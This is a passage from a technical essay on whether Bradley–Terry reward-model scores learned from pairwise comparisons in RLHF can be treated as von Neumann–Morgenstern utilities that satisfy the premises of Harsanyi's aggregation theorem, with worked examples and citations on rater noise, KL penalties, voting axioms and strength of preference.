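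Choice frequencies show only that B's utility is between the other two, unless we assume something about how the errors relate to the utilities. A different increasing function could assign the same three qualities utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0. A rater with that function would choose between single responses with the same frequencies, but would accept any lottery with more than a 10% chance of A in place of B.

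### Spelling mistakes and dangerous advice

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum give a more concrete reason to distrust choice frequencies. Raters will nearly always choose a response over an otherwise identical one with an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health information over dangerously wrong medical advice. Both choices have a frequency close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally important.

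The same thing can happen within a single prompt. Let A be sound medical advice, B the same advice with a misspelled word, and C advice that could injure someone. If raters choose A over B 99.9% of the time, and B over C just as often, B's score is halfway between the other two. Few people would trade B for an even chance of A or C to get rid of the spelling mistake.

Developers learn least about the size of a score gap from the most lopsided comparisons. A choice frequency of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and 99.99% to a gap of 9.2, but telling the two apart takes thousands of repetitions of the same question. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error in fitted score differences that is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and predicted choice probabilities. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and about 1,000 when p is 99.9%.

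Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters in preference datasets usually compare a given pair of responses only once, and a single comparison can't show how often raters would prefer one response to the other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public leaderboards, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, there are often only half as many comparisons as responses. The reward model therefore has to generalize from other pairs, using a measure of similarity that its network has learned. Its score difference for A and B reflects how often responses similar to A beat responses similar to B.

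Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only comparison data can always find the developer's favourite among the available models. They assume that the developer has VNM preferences over whole language models and that the dataset records the better response in each pair without error. One cannot tell from such data whether improving the answer to one prompt is worth making the answer to another worse, yet training still makes some answers worse while improving others. In one run of direct preference optimization, they tracked 100 held-out examples, and the loss on 27 of them was higher than at the start.

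Their theorem sets aside noise, which the Bradley–Terry model uses to recover the missing information. The argument about spelling is needed to show that noise is an unreliable source of that information. Whitfill and Slocum also derive from the formula a distribution of how much raters would pay for an improvement. When they asked raters, the distribution of the amounts given did not match it.

### Differences that are hard to notice

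With spelling and medicine, a small difference is as easy to notice as a large one. Xing studies the opposite problem, where an important difference is hard to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

attention × (difference in value) + default.

"Value" here means the rater's judgement after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier is large for differences that are easy to check, such as a missing paragraph, and small for those that take work to find, such as a false step in a long argument. The default covers tendencies unrelated to value, such as picking the response on the left. Xing motivates the equation with the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out more, but does not fully derive it from that theory.

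A choice frequency near 50% can mean that two responses are about equally good or that raters failed to see a large difference between them. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model treats the responses as about equally good.

Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, with values of 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. Raters easily notice the difference between B and C but tend to miss what makes A better than both. The table uses attention multipliers from the range where Xing reports that the result holds.

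| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Raters pick the better one | Fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

A majority picks the better option in every pair. But the log-odds do not fit the formula, which requires 2.4 for A over C. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because B beats C easily, while A beats both B and C only narrowly. A reward model with these scores would favour B, although A is the best response.

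This is worse than the earlier counterexample, where the scores at least had the right order. Unlike that problem, though, it can be detected in the data, because the log-odds fail to add up. Xing looked for it in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. After discarding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, whereas sampling error alone would produce an average of 2.5%. If the formula were true, a discrepancy this large would arise less than 1% of the time.

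The failure is statistically clear, but the best-fitting scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. When Xing counts ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakens to a probability of 6%. Xing adds that combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. On this evidence, the Bradley–Terry formula describes the votes well but not perfectly.

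A Bradley–Terry model can fit well even if its scores are not utilities. If raters favor a familiar format, and this adds a fixed bonus to each response that uses it, the log-odds still add up exactly, and the scores include the bonus as if it were value. Uneven attention can also produce a perfect fit. A rater with values of 1, 0.9 and 0 would make the choices implied by scores of 4, 2 and 0 if her attention multipliers were 20 for A against B, 2.2 for B against C, and 4 for A against C. Xing proves that once defaults can vary between pairs, any set of values can explain any set of choice probabilities. A larger network or more labels of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

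### When the right order is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter that the gaps are wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 lead to the same choice as utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. The same applies whenever a system can choose the best available action in each situation.

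If only the order of responses matters, developers do not need the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and colleagues compared it with ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether a response had won its comparison from that response alone. They used six language models and two datasets, with existing reward models in place of human raters, and judged the results by best-of-N sampling with N = 500. The classifiers generally did better and were less affected by wrong labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These results support the argument in the case of best-of-N sampling, which depends only on order.

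Training with a KL penalty does depend on the gaps between scores. With equal starting shares and λ at 1, as before, scores of 4, 2 and 0 produce a policy that gives A about 87% of the time, B 12% and C 2%. If we instead use the rater's VNM utilities, multiplied by 4 so that A and C still score 4 and 0, the shares become 59%, 40% and 1%.

Adding utilities across people also requires more than each person's ranking. If Ruth's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0 and Sam's are 0, 0.6 and 1, the sums are 1, 1.3 and 1, so B is best. Squaring every number preserves each person's ranking but changes the sums to 1, 0.85 and 1, which makes B the worst. Harsanyi's theorem is about such sums, so we can't justify applying it to learned rewards by pointing out that a reward model can do without accurate gaps between scores for other purposes.

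### The assumption that would make scores utilities

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that the counterexample depends on where the error enters. The rater misjudged the quality of a response, and her utility function then turned quality into utility. Suppose instead that the error comes last. A person faced with any lottery L, including a response for certain, values it at

E[u] under L + ε,

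where u is the person's VNM utility and ε is a Gumbel error with the same scale s for every lottery, drawn independently each time. For two sure responses, the log-odds of choosing A over B are then (u(A) − u(B))/s. The Bradley–Terry score equals u/s plus a constant, and since s is positive, this is a VNM utility.

Chen and Liu make this assumption about an investor in *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, though they estimate the utility from choices between lotteries. The fixed part of a person's valuation must be expected VNM utility, the error must be added after taking the expectation, and the size of the error must not depend on the options. Comparisons of single responses cannot test this, because the rater with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 answers them the same way as someone who fits the assumption, but a question about a lottery could.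 If scores of 4, 2 and 0 were utilities with constant noise, the rater would choose a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C over B about 60% of the time, because the lottery's expected score is 0.4 higher. The rater with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 would usually choose B.

There is good evidence that people's choices between lotteries are noisy. Chen and Liu cite a finding that risky choices are consistent about 75–85% of the time. This finding does not show that the noise has a constant size, or that it is the same for lotteries as for pieces of text. Economists have modelled the noise in different ways. According to Chen and Liu, John Hey and Chris Orme added a normally distributed error of fixed size to expected utility, while David Buschena and David Zilberman let the size of the error vary from one decision to the next. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave axioms for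 a model with no added error, in which the utility function varies at random. A person in their model maximizes expected utility at every moment, but the log-odds of choosing A over B need not be proportional to any difference in utility.

Constant noise also leads to an implausible prediction. Suppose A scores 4 and C scores 0, and a rater chooses between A for certain and a lottery with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of C. The lottery's average score is 3.96, so the model predicts that the rater chooses A only 51% of the time. But a rater who prefers A to C would almost always refuse the lottery, because it only adds a chance of something worse. Noise must therefore be much smaller for this choice than for a choice between two long responses that differ in many ways. If noise depends on how easy the options are to compare, equal score gaps need not be equal differences in VNM utility.

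## Whether the trained policy meets the two collective premises

Harsanyi's other two premises are that the collective maximizes expected utility and that it respects the preferences everyone shares (the Pareto condition). In RLHF, the natural candidate for the collective preference is the training objective, because it assigns every policy a value and so ranks them all. If the objective is the average score, it satisfies the first premise whatever the scores are. Whether it satisfies the Pareto condition depends on how the scores relate to what raters want.

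### A lottery for every prompt

A language model answers many prompts, so its policy is a collection of lotteries over responses, one for each prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum work out what a developer's preference over such collections looks like if it satisfies the four VNM axioms. They consider one developer, so nobody has to combine raters yet. The axioms hold exactly when there is a number r(x, y) for each prompt x and response y such that the developer ranks policies by

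Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x)·r(x, y).

In words, one takes the expected number for each prompt and adds these up over all prompts.

The proof uses a result about choice under uncertainty. Economists define an "act" as something that yields one lottery in each possible state of the world, such as one lottery if it rains and another if it stays dry. A policy has the same form, with prompts in place of states. Economists also usually assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum drop this assumption because a good answer to one prompt can be useless for another.

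They also prove how much freedom the numbers have. Two sets of numbers, r₁ and r₂, represent the same preference exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b(x) can differ between prompts because every policy answers every prompt, so the constants add the same amount to every policy's reward. This helps because the Bradley–Terry formula also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. But the multiplier a must be the same for all prompts.

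### Trading one prompt against another

Comparisons within a prompt cannot establish that common multiplier. Suppose a developer values responses A, B and C to one prompt at 1, 0.7 and 0. A second prompt has two possible responses, E and F, and E is better by some amount g. If one policy answers with A and F and another with B and E, the policy that chooses A and F does better by 0.3 on the first prompt and worse by g on the second. It is therefore better overall if g is 0.1 and worse if g is 1. The developer would prefer E to F for any positive g, so that comparison does not reveal the size of g. Lotteries over E and F would not help, because the developer would always choose the one with the highest chance of E.

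In Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof, only two policies are available, and each is better on one of two prompts. Two possible developers agree about every prompt taken separately but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different policies. Both would produce the same dataset, so a training method that uses only the dataset must select the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong for one of them. The developers also agree about all lotteries within each prompt, so adding such lotteries to the dataset would not help, and the method needs some information that spans prompts.

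The paper's example has three prompts. On one, the first model corrects a serious medical error, which is worth 100 on the paper's scale. On the other two, the second model does better on minor points worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on more prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

Bradley–Terry training sets the missing multiplier by assumption. A score gap of 2 counts equally on every prompt because it represents the same 88% choice rate. In the random utility model, the score is v/s, where s is the scale of the noise, so equal score gaps represent equal differences in value only if s is the same everywhere. If raters are twice as noisy when they read long technical answers, an improvement there receives half the score gap of an equally valuable improvement elsewhere. The weights also depend on the mix of training prompts, so if developers double the number of coding prompts,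 coding counts for twice as much relative to every other topic.

The multiplier would not affect the result if training could find the best response to each prompt separately. It matters because a network has limited capacity, and because a limit on how far the policy may move overall means that moving further on one prompt leaves less room to move on others.

### How much comparisons can miss

Whitfill and Slocum show that comparisons may fail to identify the best policy, which leaves open whether the policy found is nearly as good. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi use a tool from voting theory to answer this question in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025). In their model, pretraining gives a language model a fixed set of strategies for answering, and later training only teaches it which strategy to use when. The language model cannot tell every prompt apart, so it has to treat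 many prompts alike. Prompts are then like voters and strategies like candidates, since the strategies can be ranked for each prompt by how well they answer it.

The following numbers fit their introductory example. The model cannot tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
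| Short answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Long derivation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Short answer with a check | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule. The Borda count selects the short answer, although the short answer with a check has the highest total. Adding the check makes the answer slightly worse on two prompts and much better on the third, but rankings do not show the size of these differences.

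Their main theorem shows that, for every pretrained model and every method that learns from comparisons, there is a utility function for which the best achievable policy beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are many more prompts than strategies or internal representations. Noise does not necessarily help. If raters choose a response with a probability equal to its share of the two responses' combined utility (a Bradley–Terry model without the exponential), the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

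These are worst cases, and they don't show that ordinary training loses nearly as much. An experiment tested whether compromise strategies suffer in practice, using 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one that backtracked to recheck earlier steps and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, but training on it discourages a habit that could help the model on harder questions. The experiment would be more persuasive with human raters. In theory, a small number of direct ratings of utility can keep the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

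### The KL penalty and independence

RLHF maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty. The discussion so far has left out the penalty, which matters for the expected utility premise.

In the example of Ruth and Sam, with equal weights, A and C each have a total utility of 1. Suppose the starting model produces A half the time and C half the time, and λ is 1. A policy that always produces A has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the starting model, so its value after the penalty is about 0.31. The same is true of a policy that always produces C. The even mixture is identical to the starting model, so its penalty is zero and its value is 1.

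The objective therefore ranks the mixture above two options that it ranks equally. This violates independence for the same reason that a strict preference for Diamond's coin toss does. The violation occurs for any positive λ, since the mixture always scores λ·ln 2 higher.

The problem also arises without ties. The policy trained earlier on scores of 4, 2 and 0, with an even starting model and λ at 1, gives A about 87% of the time and otherwise B or C. A collective that maximized expected utility and could choose freely would pick this mixture only if it were indifferent among all three responses. The penalized objective can also violate the Pareto condition. Suppose every rater likes A best. Always producing A scores 4 and incurs a penalty of ln 3, for a net value of 2.90, while the trained mixture has a net value of 3.04. The objective therefore ranks the mixture higher, even though every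 rater would prefer to receive A every time.

A natural reply is that the penalty limits which policies training may choose but does not rank them. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a KL penalty is equivalent to restricting the choice to policies within some distance of the starting model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adopt the same interpretation and define RLHF as choosing the policy with the highest average score within a fixed KL distance. In the example, the trained mixture has a KL divergence of 0.66 and an average score of 3.70, and no policy at that distance or closer has a higher average. Always producing A would score 4, but its divergence of 1.10 exceeds the limit. On this interpretation, training chooses the best policy available, and doing so violates no axiom even though a better policy exists outside the limit.

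This is a good defence when the penalty exists because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text, but it requires developers to choose λ to suit the unit of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the preferences of an expected utility maximizer unchanged, but if λ stays at 1, the share of A rises from 87% to 98%. A fixed λ therefore corresponds to a fixed limit only while the scores stay the same.

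The defence does not work for someone who wants the mixture for its own sake. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers five people, three of whom prefer one response and two the other. A model that always gives the majority's response ignores the other two people, so the paper suggests giving the responses 60% and 40% of the time. It proposes requiring this "preference matching" whenever one distribution over responses can reproduce all the pairwise choice rates. The paper's reason is fairness, and a collective that strictly prefers the 60–40 mixture to both of its components violates independence. Whether the trained policy's randomness conflicts with Harsanyi's premise therefore depends on why developers accept the randomness.

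### When every rater prefers the same response

The Pareto condition can also fail in the reward model, before any policy training. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate two requirements from voting theory, even when every rater supplies a complete ranking. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater ranks one response above another, the fitted scores do too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it.

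Their proof concerns linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features. The last layer of many reward models computes such a sum from features that earlier layers have computed. The construction uses three responses, P, Q and R, and a slightly altered copy of each. In the following version, three quarters of raters weight the two features by 1 and 4, and the rest weight them by −1 and 0.

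| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Majority's value | Minority's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.5 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater prefers R′ to R, but the fitted model scores R higher. The best-fitting weights are about 0.71 for the first feature and 0.08 for the second. The large positive weight on the first feature explains most of the majority's choices, leaving little for the second to explain. R′ has slightly less of the first feature than R, so it scores lower. This mistake adds very little to the fitting loss because the two responses are so similar. The loss for that pair is 0.73, compared with 0.69 if the model scored them equally.

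The majority likes R′ for its small gain in the second feature, and the minority likes it for its small drop in the first. Any weighted sum of the raters' own values would put R′ above R, provided the weights are non-negative and not all zero. The fitted score is therefore not the kind of sum that Harsanyi's theorem would require under a suitable Pareto condition.

This failure depends on the features being fixed. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier result that Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality if every response can have its own unrestricted score. Real reward models fall between the two cases, because training also adjusts the features. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not measure how often such reversals occur.

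They also looked for a better rule. Fitting a linear model to the majority's choice in each pair, regardless of the size of the majority, restores pairwise majority consistency. But they prove that every linear rule that uses only majority choices can still violate Pareto optimality. They then adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Their version fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear model could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both requirements, but it produces only a ranking, so the gaps between scores have no meaning.

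### One rater for each pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why ordinary RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic requirements, and they find an answer in how developers collect data. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of responses. Different pairs may have different raters, and the answers may form a cycle in which response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Under this assumption, they prove that Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which means that if a response wins a majority against every other response, it gets the highest score. The proof applies to models that can give each response its own score. Fitting such a model ranks responses by the share of their comparisons they win. With one comparison for each pair, that share depends only on the number of wins, and a response that beats all the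 others has the most wins.

The authors argue that it is realistic to assume only one rater judges each pair, because a second rater would double the cost of a comparison. They quote OpenAI researchers who in 2022 gave raters between four and nine responses to rank for each prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person. If 60% of all raters prefer A to C, the one rater who compares them has a 40% chance of preferring C. The theorem ensures that the scores agree with a consistent set of recorded answers, but not that those answers reflect what most people want.

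Xiao and colleagues also prove that Pareto optimality can still fail under the same assumption. If each pair is compared once, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best-fitting scores are all equal even though each comparison has a clear winner. They do not consider this a serious defect, since no ranking can agree with all three answers. It also does not violate Harsanyi's condition, because one recorded answer does not establish that everyone agrees.

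One proposal for datasets with several raters per pair is to replace the individual answers with the majority's choice before fitting. If every rater has ranked all the responses and each response can have its own score, the result satisfies both Pareto optimality and the majority conditions. However, this method treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority as the same data point, so it discards the frequencies from which the Bradley–Terry model infers the gaps between scores.

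### When every rater prefers the same lottery

Harsanyi's Pareto condition is more demanding than these voting requirements because it applies to lotteries, not just to single responses. Scores that reverse a unanimous preference between responses violate it, but scores that respect every such preference may still violate it.

This can happen even when all raters are alike. Suppose they are all like the earlier rater, whose choices fit scores of 4, 2 and 0 but whose utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0. The reward model ranks the responses as they do and satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' requirements. Yet the lottery with 60% A and 40% C gets a higher average score than B, although every rater prefers B.

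A developer might face this choice if the model cannot produce A reliably. A confident, detailed style might result in A when the model knows the subject and C when it doesn't, while a cautious style always results in B. If the model cannot tell whether it knows the subject, the choice is between B and the lottery. The Bradley–Terry scores then favor a policy that nobody wants, without any disagreement among raters or error in the ranking of responses.

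If raters have VNM utilities and the objective is an average score, two of the three premises of Harsanyi's theorem hold. If the scores are also not a weighted sum of the raters' utilities plus a constant, the theorem implies that the remaining premise must fail, so there are two lotteries that have different average scores even though every rater is indifferent between them. To use the theorem to show that the scores are such a sum, we would therefore first have to show that the objective respects unanimity over lotteries, which comparisons of single responses cannot establish.

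Some difficulties would remain even if the noise in raters' choices perfectly reflected how strongly they prefer one response to another. Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that rater's own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by a common factor β. Under this model, enough repeated comparisons from one rater would reveal all the gaps between that rater's utilities. But if each rater answers only once, the data contain an average of different people's choice probabilities. Because the Bradley–Terry curve is not a straight line, that average does not determine the average utility. When β = 5, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, yet for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the highest possible average utility.

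Standard RLHF can do much worse when training must stay close to the starting model. Its worst-case loss grows exponentially with β, and for some ways of selecting pairs it has no limit at any fixed β. The paper finds that another method, which searches for the policy that holds up best in head-to-head comparisons with other policies, achieves the smallest possible worst-case loss. However, low average utility does not by itself prove a Pareto violation, since it could also come from giving some raters much more weight than others.

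### When the order of responses is enough

These problems with lotteries don't arise if raters are all alike and the system always returns the single best response to each prompt, as best-of-N sampling nearly does. A ranking can also be enough for training with a KL penalty, if utilities have a known form. Aouad and colleagues consider utilities that are linear in a list of features. Each comparison shows whether the change in features from one response to the other raises utility. If the set of responses is dense enough, these comparisons determine the relative weights of all the features, and so the whole utility up to a positive multiplier and a constant. The unknown multiplier only rescales the penalty strength λ, so developers can still find the full range of policies that different penalty strengths would produce.

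This argument uses linearity to set the spacing between utilities, as the Bradley–Terry model uses the shape of the noise, and the assumption can be just as wrong. For the rater described above, utility flattens as quality rises. A method that assumes utility is linear in quality would assign A, B and C the values 4, 2 and 0, and would again recommend the lottery that she rejects.

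## Strength of preference and attitude to risk

To learn the gaps between a rater's utilities, developers could ask how much better one response is than another. Many preference datasets already record this in grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". These grades describe a strength-of-preference utility, but Harsanyi's theorem is about sums of VNM utilities. The grades therefore support its first premise only if the two scales agree or a known function converts one into the other.

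### Comparing improvements

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, define the scale by comparing improvements. A strength-of-preference utility v gives each outcome a number such that the step up from x to w seems larger to the person than the step up from z to y exactly when

v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z).

Like a VNM utility, v is cardinal.

The earlier rater's choices fit Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and her VNM utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose she can find other responses that lead from C up to A in ten steps that each seem to her an equal improvement, and B is six steps up. Her strength-of-preference utility for B is then 0.6.

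| Scale | Position of B, with C at 0 and A at 1 | Chance of A above which a gamble between A and C has a higher average than B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.5 | 50% |
| Strength-of-preference utility | 0.6 | 60% |
| VNM utility | 0.9 | 90% |

The last row describes what she would choose. Ranking options by average strength would put a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C above B, but she would refuse that gamble.

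### How attitude to risk bends the scale

Dyer and Sarin explain the difference with oranges. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. Economists usually call this person risk averse, because the flip yields four oranges on average. But perhaps going from no oranges to three seems as good to this person as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway between none and eight in strength of preference, which is enough to explain the indifference. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

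In general, we can write a person's VNM utility as u = f(v). The function f always increases, because both scales rank sure outcomes in the same order. If f is a straight line, the person is relatively risk neutral. If it flattens as v rises, the person is relatively risk averse, and if it steepens, relatively risk seeking. These labels can differ from the usual ones. Suppose someone judges gambles by the average amount of money, but each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. That person is risk neutral in the usual sense but relatively risk seeking.

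David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person should be equally risk averse at every point on the strength scale. For a risk-averse person this means that, with C at 0 and A at 1,

u = (1 − exp(−k·v)) / (1 − exp(−k)), with k > 0.

The rater who places B at 0.6 by strength and 0.9 by gambles has a k of about 3.4. Her VNM utility for a response halfway up the strength scale is 0.85. She would accept a response only 19% of the way from C to A on that scale instead of a coin flip between A and C.

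One could remove the difference between the scales by defining the step from C to B as larger than the step from B to A whenever the rater prefers B to a coin flip between A and C. The function f would then always be a straight line. According to Dyer and Sarin, Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on strength of preference for the outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote on the question in 1954, and Peter Fishburn rejected treating the two scales as the same, because the axioms for strength of preference do not mention risk.

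Sarin (1982), in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, worked out what is required for strength of preference and VNM utility to share a scale. Suppose a coin decides which response the rater gets. The VNM independence axiom requires her to prefer A to B on heads whatever tails would bring. Sarin's condition also requires A's advantage over B on heads to seem equally large whatever tails would bring. A rater can satisfy every VNM axiom and still violate this condition, for example if A's advantage seems larger to her when tails would bring C. The VNM axioms therefore do not guarantee that the two scales agree.

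### People measured both ways

By the early 1980s, psychologists and decision theorists had begun testing whether the scales agree in practice, for example in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (Krzysztofowicz, 1983). The later results conflict.

Smidts (1997), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, interviewed 253 farmers in two consecutive years about the prices they might get for their produce, and measured both utilities for each farmer. A straight line clearly did not fit the relationship between the two utilities. An exponential curve, the form that Bell and Raiffa recommended, fitted better. Most of the farmers were relatively risk seeking, unlike the rater in the example, and they differed substantially from one another. The typical attitude did not change significantly between the two years, but a farmer's result in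 the first year was a poor predictor of that farmer's result in the second.

In a French experiment, the two scales agreed. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, interviewed 50 economics students individually about sums of money and kept the answers of 47. For the measure based on risk, each student named an amount t₁ that made these two gambles equally good:

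- a one-third chance of t₁, and otherwise 1,000 francs;
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000.

The experimenters then replaced 5,000 with t₁, asked for t₂, and continued up to t₆. Each step up compensates for the same loss of 1,000 francs at the same odds, so each step adds the same utility, even for a student who gives too much or too little weight to a one-third chance. For the measure without risk, each student named an amount s₂ such that going from t₁ to s₂ was as much of an improvement as going from 5,000 francs to t₁, and continued up to s₆.

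If the scales agree, the two series should match. On average, t₂ was 11,002 francs and s₂ was 11,482, while t₃ was 14,244 and s₃ was 15,076. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 47 people whose answers varied widely, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Abdellaoui and colleagues compared only group averages because the data on individual students were too noisy. The stakes were also hypothetical.

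They also used a more familiar method with 34 of the students, asking them to name the sure amount they found as good as a gamble. When the gamble had a one-third chance of the better prize, the resulting utilities matched those from the other methods. When it had a two-thirds chance, they did not match if the experimenters assumed expected utility. Earlier studies had found that people typically treat a two-thirds chance as about 0.51 and leave a one-third chance nearly unchanged. When the experimenters corrected for this using prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people act as if they distorted probabilities, all four methods gave the same curve.

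This result supports Harsanyi's first premise less than it may seem to. Without correction, the students' choices do not fit any VNM utility, because the inferred utility changes with the probability in the question. Strength of preference agrees with the utility inferred after correcting for distorted probabilities. Someone who regards the distortion as a mistake can treat the corrected utility as the one the students would use if they reasoned carefully, which is the kind of idealization Harsanyi allowed. In that case, part of our rater's gap between 0.6 and 0.9 may come from a mistake about a 90% chance.

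Distorted probabilities may also explain some of the earlier disagreement. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville, in which results from different gambling methods differed as much from each other as from riskless judgements. Gambling questions can still provide information that other questions miss. In *Assessing the construct validity of risk attitude*, Pennings and Smidts (2000) interviewed 346 owner-managers of Dutch hog farms. They found that lottery-based measures predicted the farmers' actual market behaviour better than a scale built from agreement with written statements, while the scale agreed better with what the farmers reported about themselves.

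These experiments concern money and prices, where people can easily name an intermediate outcome. Raters comparing two long texts have no such continuous scale, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement from them.

### Grades, margins and response times

In 2023 Meta used graded comparisons to train the reward models for Llama 2. Raters marked how much better the chosen response was, and the training loss included a margin m that grew with the grade:

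loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

A pair with a large margin has a high loss until the network scores the chosen response well above the other. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3.

The fitted gap depends on how often raters agree as well as on the margin, so the margin should not be read as the distance that the rater reported. Suppose 88% of raters choose A over B, and everyone gives the difference the same grade. The best-fitting gap is 2 without a margin, about 2.9 if m is 1, and about 4.9 if m is 3. If every rater chooses A, the best-fitting gap is infinite with or without a margin. The developer also chooses the number for each grade, so the scale of the margins does not come from the raters.

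Another approach turns grades into probabilities. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) gives the example of treating "slightly better" as a 60% preference. The corresponding Bradley–Terry gap is the log-odds of 60%, or 0.41, so this target is finite, unlike a margin. In the paper's experiments, finer grades improved reward models on familiar and unfamiliar data, and so did including some tied pairs. The method assumes that grades are, on average, correct estimates of how likely people are to prefer a response. A rater who thinks that everyone would notice a trivial improvement should therefore give it a high grade, whereas a measure of preference strength would require a low one.

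By 2026, several public datasets included scores or grades, but *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, finds that most large-scale training still relies mainly on binary choices. In its analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset with choices, scores and written comments, binary choices contained most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference, and scores added only a little. This suggests why developers might be content with binary choices. The analysis measures how well the labels reveal a preference, but it does not test whether scores would help with a choice between a small improvement on one prompt and a large one on another. According to the survey, raters also use numerical scales inconsistently and tend to favour the middle.

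Response times are a cheaper source of information about strength, because raters do not have to answer an extra question. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, fit one utility U to both choices and times. In one version of their model, the expected time for a comparison of a and b is

exp(−c₁·|U(a) − U(b)| − c₂),

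where c₂ captures how fast the person generally is and c₁ how much a difference in utility speeds the choice up. They tested the approach on 30 people who chose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and report that the additional data improved the fit to people's preferences. For reward models, the difficulty is that speed reflects how easily a rater can tell two responses apart. Raters may reject a misspelled word in a second and need minutes to find an error in a proof.

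### Asking raters what they would pay

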